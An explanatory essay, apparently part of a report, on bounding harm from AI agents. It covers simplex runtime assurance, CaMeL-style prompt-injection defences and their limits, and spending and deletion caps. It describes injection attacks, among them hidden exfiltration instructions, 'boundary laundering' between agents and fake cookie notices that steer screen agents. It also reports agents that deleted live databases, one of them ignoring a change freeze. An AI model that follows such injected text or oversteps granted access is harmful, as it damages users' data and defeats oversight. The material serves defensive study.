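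The team found that the proof worked with a maximum time between checks of √(L/A), where L is the distance from the starting point to the line. With L at 100 metres and A at 4 m/s², this is 5 seconds. In that time a vehicle starting from rest could travel 50 metres and reach 20 m/s, and it would need the other 50 metres to stop. The researchers had not specified this requirement in advance, and they say that working through the proof helped them discover it.

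*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the method to three drone problems: following another drone, avoiding one coming head-on, and staying inside a fixed area. In the third, an untrusted controller flies freely inside a circle. If the drone leaves the circle, a trusted controller turns it around and flies it back to the centre. The surrounding warning zone must be at least as wide as the distance the drone might cover before the next check, plus twice its largest turning radius. A drone that flies at up to 50 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians a second and is checked every half-second would need a zone 525 metres wide. More frequent checks would narrow the zone by at most 25 metres, because the rest is room to turn.

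These proofs are about mathematical models of the vehicles. The NASA team explicitly leaves aside the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

### Doing without a verified backup

It can be hard to find a trusted controller and its recoverable region. One approach is to look for a mathematical function that separates recoverable states from the others. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) applies this approach to simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers have a direct method when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, but not when they are nonlinear.

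Their alternative, black-box simplex, does not require a verified backup controller. The switch stores a plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. The plan must be permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe if it follows the plan and then repeats the last command forever. For a car, the plan might be to pull over and stop. Each step works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
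2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The switch checks whether the plan is permanently safe. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the switch keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command in the stored plan, and the switch removes that command unless it is the only one left.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. By the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the switch accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is another induction: the stored plan is safe at the start, the switch replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the system carries out the plan's first command.

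A switch that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem but be useless. The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the untrusted controller keeps full control. Each of the untrusted controller's commands must leave some permanently safe plan available, the backup controller must always find such a plan, and the switch must accept every safe plan it gets.

The researchers tested the design in simulations. In one, seven robots had to cross a circle without colliding. At step 11, the backup controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed, so the switch rejected it and safely used the stored plan instead. In a harder test with 12 robots, the switch fell back on stored plans ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the minimum of 1.7.

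The other case study used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks, compressed from a collision-avoidance system whose designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while black-box simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while black-box simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-box simplex also interfered less when it didn't need to. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone made large detours that kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet for black-box simplex.

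A half-foot margin is enough in a simulation where the switch predicts the motion exactly, but a real gust of wind could easily move the aircraft farther than that. The researchers did add sensor errors and disturbances to a robot example, where computing every position the robots might reach took only about two milliseconds on a laptop. However, the robots had much simpler equations of motion than the aircraft.

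Checking plans for the aircraft is slower. The laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Faster code or more processors would help. When a check takes too long, the system stays safe by following its stored plan, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* says the design is a poor fit for systems where this happens often.

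Black-box simplex therefore removes the backup controller from the trusted base, but depends more on the switch's predictions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions in this kind of method tend to get less accurate the further ahead they go.

### The aviation standard

Aviation already has a standard for this approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, sets out how to build runtime assurance (RTA) into an aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, developed it with drones in mind, but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the terms as they stood in a late draft. They correspond closely to the parts of the simplex architecture:

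| Term in the standard | Role | In the braking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex function | The untrusted controller | Whatever normally drives the car |
| Recovery function | The trusted controller | Full braking |
| Safety monitor | Decides when to switch | Compares the gap with the threshold |
| RTA switch | Passes control to the recovery function | Sends the braking command to the brakes |
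| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Rejects distance readings that make no sense |

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the complex function's job requires, even if that is the highest level. Developers still save effort because these parts are simpler than the complex function. They may also be able to upgrade the complex function later with little recertification.

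The standard also introduces the idea of coverage. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, developers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid the aircraft from operating in that condition. A recovery function that works only in daylight, for example, would rule out night flights.

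The recovery function doesn't have to save the aircraft. In a German study of cargo drones, it ended the flight if the drone left its permitted area, to keep the drone from flying over people. Losing a drone over empty land can be acceptable if the argument's purpose is to protect people on the ground.

### What the proof needs

The safety proof holds for every possible command, but only under five conditions:

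- an accurate enough model of the physical system;
- truthful sensors;
- a known limit on how long the switch and the trusted controller take to act;
- a safe state that the system can reach;
- a switch that the untrusted controller cannot touch.

The wet road in the braking example shows what happens when the model is wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) warns that a physical failure can also make the model wrong, because damage changes how the system responds, and the original trusted controller may not work on the damaged system. Designers can allow for a range of conditions by assuming the worst of them. But if they always assumed braking of 4 m/s², the car would have to start braking at 53 metres on a dry road too, so the trusted controller would take over much more often.

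Sensor errors are just as dangerous. If the car's sensor overstates the gap by one metre, the switch could act one metre late and the car could hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, notes that an early simplex prototype, which balanced a pendulum on a moving cart, could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. She also worked on model cars that sometimes collided. She improved the camera system that located them and added a confidence estimate so that a car could stop when its position was uncertain. In trials, the improved system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. That figure is statistical, so a worst-case proof about the controller can still depend on a statistical claim about the sensors.

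The time limit has to cover the whole period from when the state changes to when the trusted controller's command takes effect. This includes the wait for the next check, the check itself and any delay in the brakes.

A reachable safe state is easy to find for a car, which can stop, but harder for an aeroplane, which has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe place, though fuel limits how long that stays safe. Designers also have to decide what counts as safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that a robot will never be moving when it collides with something. This property, called "passive safety", still allows a moving obstacle to hit a stopped robot. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop. It is less obvious what stopping safely would mean for a software agent.

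The untrusted controller must not be able to change the switch, block its commands or use up the processor time it needs. Sha calls this requirement protection, and the simplex architecture relies on partitioning to meet it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the operating system the switch runs on. Sha's group planned to put the trusted controller directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults could not affect it.

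## Can safe limits and a fallback be written for a software agent?

Suppose the company also lets its office-supplies agent edit its website's code and email suppliers. The agent could then delete the customer database with one command or send the customer list to a stranger in one email. The limits premise would have to cover these actions too.

The simplex proof for the braking car needed an accurate model, accurate sensors, a known time limit, a reachable safe state and a switch that the untrusted controller cannot interfere with. Some of these conditions are easier to meet for a software agent than for a car, and others are much harder.

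### Predicting what an action will do

A simplex switch has to predict every state the system could reach before the next check. Equations of motion make this possible for a car, but no similar equations exist for a shell command, which might do anything the agent's account permits, including starting another program that runs for weeks.

For some quantities, though, the prediction is exact. If the agent has spent S dollars this year and proposes a charge of a dollars, the new total will be S + a. The card issuer approves the charge only if:

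S + a ≤ 10,000

For an agent with a $10,000 spending cap, the recoverable region is every total up to $10,000, and the fallback is to decline all further charges. The fallback always works because the total can't rise without a new charge, so the agent never exceeds the cap, whatever it proposes. This limit needs no allowance for physical conditions such as wet roads.

Timing is easier too, because a payment service can hold a charge until it has finished the check, whereas a car keeps moving while the switch runs its check. The main danger is overlapping actions. Suppose the agent has spent $9,500, and two copies of it each propose a $400 charge at the same moment. If the service compares both charges with the old total before recording either, it approves both and the total reaches $10,300. The service can prevent this by handling one charge at a time and reserving the money as part of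 the check.

The switch also has to be out of the agent's reach. The issuer's cap meets this condition because it runs on the issuer's computers. A checker on the same machine as a coding agent may not, since the agent might edit the checker's settings. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a good way to test this kind of enforcement. The testers insert the harmful request directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker had fully taken over the model. The result then doesn't depend on the model's resistance to attacks, which a containment argument shouldn't rely on.

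### When stopping does damage

A fallback that stops a software agent may itself cause damage, whereas a stationary car is usually safe. Suppose the agent is allowed to move a million customer records to a new database and to delete each one from the old database after copying it. If the switch halts the agent after 400,000 records, a website that reads the old database can't find those 400,000 customers, and one that reads the new database can't find the other 600,000.

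Databases offer a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the whole migration is one transaction, the switch can stop it at any point and the database returns to its earlier state. But a transaction usually covers only one system, so cancelling it doesn't unsend any emails the agent has sent to customers about the move.

Black-box simplex suggests a more general rule, which is to allow an action only if a safe plan for recovering from it already exists. For the migration, the plan might be to restore a snapshot from before the agent started. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot the way the PocketOS agent deleted backups. Restoring the snapshot would also erase any orders placed since the agent started. If customers place 30 orders an hour and the agent has been working for two hours, the company loses 60 orders unless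 it recorded them elsewhere. A containment argument has to include that loss in the harm possible within the limits.

Some actions have no recovery plan, so they have to be checked beforehand. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a system for controlling agents that run on a user's own machine, includes deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing among these. Its precautions are to ask for confirmation, to cancel where the tool supports it, and to block the action if the check itself fails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests reserving the strictest approval for irreversible or externally visible actions, because people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading. A delay can also help. If the mail server holds each email for ten minutes, an employee can stop it during that time.

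The fallback can be something less than a full stop. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. It counts holding the current state, verifying a measurement and escalating the decision to someone with more authority as valid actions. In one case, the model lacks the authority to adjust the plant, and the right answer is to escalate. Escalating works as a fallback only if someone responds in time, because some tasks, such as a half-finished migration, can't be left over a weekend.

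### Rules for each tool call

A tool call is a structured request from an agent to another program, such as a payment with an amount and a payee. Several systems check each call against written rules before it runs. One of them, AgentSpec, has a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, some conditions and a response. For the example agent, a rule might apply when the agent sends an email (the trigger) and the recipient is not on the supplier list (the condition), and have the system ask an employee (the response).

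Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, summarise the results of these systems:

- AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents.
- ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents, with a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one rule in ten.
- Agent-C handles rules about the order of actions, and followed them perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks.
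- VeriGuard writes and formally verifies a policy in advance, then monitors the agent against it. Attacks on it almost never succeeded.

An agent can score perfectly on following rules and still cause harm that no rule mentions. The AgentSpec and ShieldAgent figures are statistical claims, and an agent that makes thousands of calls a day would often run into cases these safeguards miss, even without looking for them.

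A rule may also cover only one of several ways to cause the same harm. If a rule blocks the tool for deleting files, the agent can still delete them by writing and running a script. Limiting the effect is safer. For example, an operating system can refuse every write outside the project folder, whichever program attempts it.

Harm can also come from a series of calls that are each harmless. The agent may need to read the customer list and email suppliers, but it should not email the list to a supplier. *AGATE* (2026) addresses this by recording where the material in each action came from and what earlier actions did. Its checks still had trouble when an agent rewrote the contents of a call, and when an agent had a good reason to reuse content. For example, a customer's name might appear both in a stolen list and in a proper delivery request.

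### Sensors that other people can write to

A software agent gets its input from emails, web pages, files and database entries rather than a distance sensor. Other people write many of these, so an attacker can control some of what the agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, accepts that the text may be hostile and limits what it can affect. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague:

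1. A privileged model reads the request, but never the notes, and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy.

If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce a bad summary. The program has no step for sending passwords, and nothing in the notes can add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds for any text an attacker could write, as long as the interpreter works.

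CaMeL's guarantee covers attacks through untrusted text, but not faults in the privileged model. If that model writes a harmful program without being attacked, only the policy checks at each tool call can stop it. CaMeL is therefore a strong defence against attackers, but on its own it doesn't bound the harm from a faulty agent.

The policy checks rely on labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual ones, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. A value takes the most restrictive labels of everything used to produce it, so a report based on a stranger's email and the secret customer list is labeled both untrusted and secret. One policy might forbid sending secret data to anyone without permission to read it, and another might forbid using untrusted data to decide who gets paid.

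A value tends to pick up the labels of inputs that didn't influence it. This "label creep" makes the checks block harmless actions. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected each output. In one test, it removed 50% of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. The agent gets more done, but the labels then support only a statistical claim, not a worst-case one.

### What the protection costs

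Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw and another system, Progent, each completed 59 and let some attacks through. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, so how much CaMeL reduces task completion probably depends a lot on the models and the setup.

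FIDES, a related design, also tracks labels but plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES only modestly reduces the number of tasks completed. *Language-Based Agent Control*, another 2026 design, lets the model that reads untrusted text keep using tools, subject to label checks. In that paper's tests, the design completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL on one part of AgentDojo with the policies on.

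The absence of successful attacks in these tests is weaker evidence of security than it looks. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 629 attacks supports a success rate below about 0.5%, and only for attacks like those in the benchmark. In the *Language-Based Agent Control* comparison, both designs resisted all 105 attacks even with policy enforcement turned off, so the test could not show whether the policies helped. The design itself is the best reason to trust control-flow integrity, and the benchmarks are more useful for measuring its drawbacks.

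### Two safe agents can make an unsafe system

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other work, even if CaMeL protects each one.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the coordinator's planner sees the instruction. The coordinator then puts the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the instruction as trusted text and adds the email to its plan.

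The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as the agents can pass one tool's results to another.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can use in its program but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

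On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

A containment argument for a group of agents can't just combine the arguments for each agent, because messages between agents are another permitted channel that needs its own check.

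### Clicks have no fixed meaning

Policies work best when the effect of a tool call is clear from its contents. A payment call, for example, includes an amount and a payee. But an agent that operates a screen sends only the coordinates of a click, and that click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents of this kind. The planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for each situation it predicts. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. The protected system retained up to 57% of a leading model's unprotected performance with five attempts at each task, but only about 28% with one attempt.

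An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent follows. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but their attacks got past both. For an agent that works through a screen, CaMeL therefore still supports a worst-case claim about which actions are in the plan, but only a statistical claim about where on the screen the agent performs them.

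### Checks at three different times

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet when the check runs. Their example is a care-home robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. It has three layers of checks:

- The user layer examines the plan before the robot starts. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
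- The operational layer examines the surroundings. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer watches the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, a guarantee that holds if an assumption is true. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's assumption.

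The argument that three layers are necessary rests on three requirements. Someone must authorise the plan before the robot acts, because many actions are irreversible. Judging the surroundings requires observing them, and judging the movement has to wait until the robot sets off. If a designer merges the user and operational layers, the robot has to either guess what the surroundings will be like or start without authorisation. Merging the operational and functional layers leaves the motion controller without a settled verdict to rely on. A merged user and functional layer would still have to do its two jobs at different times.

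The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under the proof, one program can do all three checks in order and count as three hidden layers. But the point about timing still applies to software agents. Suppose an employee approves the deletion of an old database at 9:00 because a good copy exists. If the copy becomes corrupted at 9:30, only a check at the moment of deletion can prevent the loss.

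The researchers also derive a bound. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Then:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

The robot example uses illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the three layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. In the worst case, no two layers fail on the same occasion, and there is a failure 23% of the time. The robot is therefore safe at least 77% of the time, whether or not the layers are independent.

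An exact version multiplies the probability for the user layer by the probability that each later layer works, given that the earlier ones did:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|O,U = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Each of these layers checks something different, so all three have to work. If the operational layer's probability drops to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

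The paper also gives a lower bound of 0.830, which is wrong because the exact figure from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula for the bound adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together but leaves out the chance that all three do, so it overstates safety. The 0.826 and the 0.857 should also be equal, since both are meant to be exact. They differ because the illustrative inputs contradict each other.

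Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as targets for certification rather than certificates. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities for language-model agents, because each step in a run depends on the steps before it, and a new model requires new estimates. Even with good estimates, the bound would cover only how often failures happen, so the harm from a failure would need a separate limit.

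### Estimating risk across several theories

Fixed limits require someone to decide in advance how much is too much. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guard that instead estimates the risk of each action. The guard has a collection of theories about how the world works. Each theory predicts what the guard will observe and gives a probability that an action causes harm. The guard gives each theory a prior weight, then increases the weight of those that predict the observations well.

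Suppose the agent wants to delete a file:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file is an unused copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| A weekly report uses the file | 9% | 2% |
| The billing system depends on the file | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.9%, so a guard that used the average and blocked actions with a risk above 5% would allow the deletion. A cautious guard uses the highest risk that any plausible theory gives. If the billing theory is plausible, that risk is 60%, so the guard blocks the deletion.

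The guard ranks theories by weight and treats a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guard drops the billing theory when α is 0.05, because the theory would need a weight of 5%, but keeps it when α is 0.005.

Now let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept, and let P(true) be the prior weight of the true theory. The main result is that if α < δ × P(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

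true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories

The proof uses the fact that observations come from the true theory, so the inverse of that theory's weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P(true), which is more than α. Because the weights add up to 1, the true theory then always passes the plausibility test, and the highest estimate among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true value.

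This guarantee can require a very cautious guard. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000. The guard then has to take into account some very unlikely theories, a few of which may predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a simple game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. With a low α, explosions were rare, but the guard rejected nearly every action. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average.

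Limiting the risk of each action is also not enough to limit the total risk. In the game, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion 93% of the time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is in the guard's collection, that the collection is countable (its theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that harm is a yes-or-no event. It also assumes that the guard can calculate the weights, which in practice would probably require a neural network. An agent might learn to exploit that network's errors, which the researchers list as an open problem.

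The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nearly all of the difficulty lies in the first assumption, that the collection includes the true theory. Knowing this requires checking that the guard's model of the world is good enough wherever harm could occur, and anyone who could check that would have little need for the guarantee.

The objection is convincing for an agent that might do anything on the internet, but weaker for narrow tasks, where engineers may be able to list the ways a system can behave. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the weight still settles on the closest available theories. But a theory can closely match everyday observations and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

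### Proofs and measurements

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies simplex most directly, to vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The AI model would help interpret the surroundings but would not control the machine directly. The paper is a research agenda, and someone would still have to prove that each system built this way is safe.

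ADMITBench uses simplex's separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check, but Misra and colleagues say that it does not have simplex's formal guarantees. It tests each proposed action for valid evidence, sufficient authority and acceptable physical consequences, among other things. An action that fails any one of these tests is ineligible. The first release covers two simulated plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

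| Work | What it proves | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Untrusted text cannot add actions to a plan, if the interpreter works | Successful attacks and completed tasks |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Their three requirements need three stages of checks | Nothing; the probabilities are illustrative |
| Bengio and colleagues | A limit on the risk of each action, if the true theory is included | Explosions and rewards in a small game |
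| Misra and colleagues | No safety property | Whether proposed actions pass a plant's checks |
| Jin and colleagues | No safety property | The paper mainly describes a design |

None of these proofs shows that an agent can always return to a safe state, which is the property that makes simplex work for a car.

### Which harms can be limits

A harm can become a checkable limit if a simple program can detect it from the proposed action and from records that the agent can't change:

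| Harm | Limit | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overspending | Amount per year | A running total |
| Sending data to strangers | Permitted destinations | A list of recipients |
| Flooding people with messages | Messages per hour | A counter and a clock |
| Damaging other files | Writes only inside one folder | Control over every write |
| Misleading advice | None so far | A judgement about what is true and relevant |
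| Subtly bad code | None so far | A full description of what the code should do |

The first four limits support worst-case claims, although an agent could still do harm while respecting all of them. The last two harms depend on meaning. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user. A document might contain a line telling the reader to forward a file to an outside address. If the agent repeats that line in a summary, the user may forward the file, even though no tool call broke a rule. Another AI model could review the summary, but this would support only a statistical claim about how often the reviewer catches such instructions.

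Tests can show that the agent's code gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to try, but a flaw may appear only in another case. The company can limit where the code runs, for example by keeping it away from the payment system until an employee has reviewed it, but that limit ends when the employee approves the code.

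## How much harm can an agent do without breaking any limit?

The consequence premise is that the harm an agent can do while every limit holds has a known maximum, L in the inequality from the first section. We can test this premise by assuming that the boundary has no gaps and every check works, then looking for the most harmful thing the agent could still do.

For the office-supplies agent, L can exceed the card's $10,000 cap because the agent can also accept a supplier's terms through a web form. If it signs a ten-year contract at $3,000 a month, billed by invoice, the company owes another $360,000 that never goes through the card. L is then at least $370,000, unless the company can get out of the contract.

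### Losses with a natural ceiling

Some losses have a natural ceiling, such as the money on a capped card or the damage from deleting a database that the company can restore. Suppose a shop takes 30 orders an hour, backs up its database every night and needs a day to restore it. If an agent deletes the database just before the next backup, the shop loses the records of 720 orders and misses up to 720 more while it is offline. The owner can work this out in advance and judge whether the business would survive it.

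The ceiling disappears if the backup doesn't work or the agent can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever restores it already has the authority to do so, without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They also drafted a registry of 536 tools that agents use, sorted into five classes by how hard each tool's effects are to undo. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, which includes tools that only read, 115 are in the highest class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo.

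### Losses without one

Leaked data fails the third condition. Anyone who receives a customer list can copy it, and the harm depends on what the recipients do with it. The company can still cap the amount leaked by limiting what the agent can read. An agent with access to 200 customer records can leak only those 200. Passwords and keys are different because the company can cancel them. If a key expires after an hour, a thief can use it only until then, but could still do a lot of harm in that time.

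When an agent publishes code that other people install, one action can harm all of them. If 100,000 companies install an update with a flaw that costs each of them $500, a single permitted upload causes $50 million in losses. Releasing the update to 1% of the companies first would limit the loss to $500,000 if the flaw showed up during that trial, but a flaw that appeared only after the trial, such as at the end of the tax year, would affect all of them.

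Bad advice multiplies in the same way and is harder to withdraw, because the developer may not know who followed it. The surest way to cap the harm is to limit how many people can get the advice or which subjects it covers, but either limit makes the agent less useful.

### Small actions add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total. If charges under $500 need no approval, an agent can make 200 charges of $499 and spend $99,800. If each request to a database can return at most 100 records, an agent can copy a million records with 10,000 requests.

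An agent can exceed even a limit on the total if the check comes too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes checks that run only after each call, so every session can overshoot once. If a call costs up to $20, a thousand sessions could together overspend by nearly $20,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, instead reserves the most a language model call could use before starting it, then settles the actual amount afterwards.

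Several agents can also exceed a limit together even when each one obeys its own rules. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives an example with a shared budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend either nothing or $45,000, and agent B either nothing or $60,000. Each sees only its own part of the system. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but the two together total $105,000.

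Database researchers call this write skew. Separate caps of $50,000 would prevent it, but then B could never make its $60,000 purchase, even in a year when A spent nothing.

Sterling solves this by making the budget an invariant, a statement that must always be true of the shared state. The agents can only propose changes. A separate program, called the meta-agent, reads the whole state and commits a change only if every invariant will still hold. For the budget, it makes the same check as the card issuer, but with one running total for both agents.

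If A's proposal arrives first, the program approves it and the total becomes $45,000. It then rejects B's proposal, which would raise the total to $105,000. Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. The reasoning behind this worst-case claim about the total resembles the simplex proof: only this program can change the state, and it never commits a change that breaks an invariant.

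The same method works for rules that aren't about money. Sterling developed it for an Arizona health programme that changes how often it pays for detailed drug tests when a patient relapses. A billing agent with an out-of-date record could approve a test that the programme no longer covers, so the final check must also use current records from the laboratory and the clinic.

The proof does not show that the invariants are the right ones. Sterling notes that the system will enforce badly written invariants too. The budget rule counts purchases, so the ten-year contract would pass unless someone had included future commitments in the total.

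Delegation gives agents another way to spend the same money twice. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents, prevents this by subtracting the new agent's allowance from the delegating agent's budget. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. The next version fixed this, but the flaw shows that even simple budget arithmetic needs verification if a containment argument depends on it.

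### A daily cap across many agents

Suppose a company runs N agents, caps each at c dollars a day, and takes D days to notice a fault that affects them all. The most they can spend in that time is N × c × D. With a cap of $200 each, the limit grows quickly:

| Agents | Cap | Most spent in one day | Most spent over a three-day weekend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 each | $200 | $600 |
| 50 | $200 each | $10,000 | $30,000 |
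| 500 | $200 each | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 500 | $200 each and $5,000 shared | $5,000 | $15,000 |

Agents that run on the same model may well fail on the same day, so the company should plan for the whole amount. A shared cap of $5,000 a day lowers that amount a lot, but 25 faulty agents could use it up by mid-morning and leave the other 475 unable to buy anything. If the cap resets at midnight, the agents can also spend $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. Applying the cap to a rolling 24-hour total prevents this.

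### Three deletions

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several of the models that broke out of test environments in 2026. In the following three cases, agents instead destroyed data using access that people had given them.

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent ignored his instructions not to proceed without approval. Lemkin got the data back, and Replit's chief executive told customers they could restore a whole project from backup with one click. The Stack reports that the company also began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Had that separation been in place, it would have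 limited the loss to test data.

The second case, from early 2026, involved DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what it manages. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he had moved to a new laptop without this file, so the agent created duplicates of everything. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked the real file into the working folder, then suggested deleting everything listed in it at once. Grigorev agreed, not realising that the file now described the live site.

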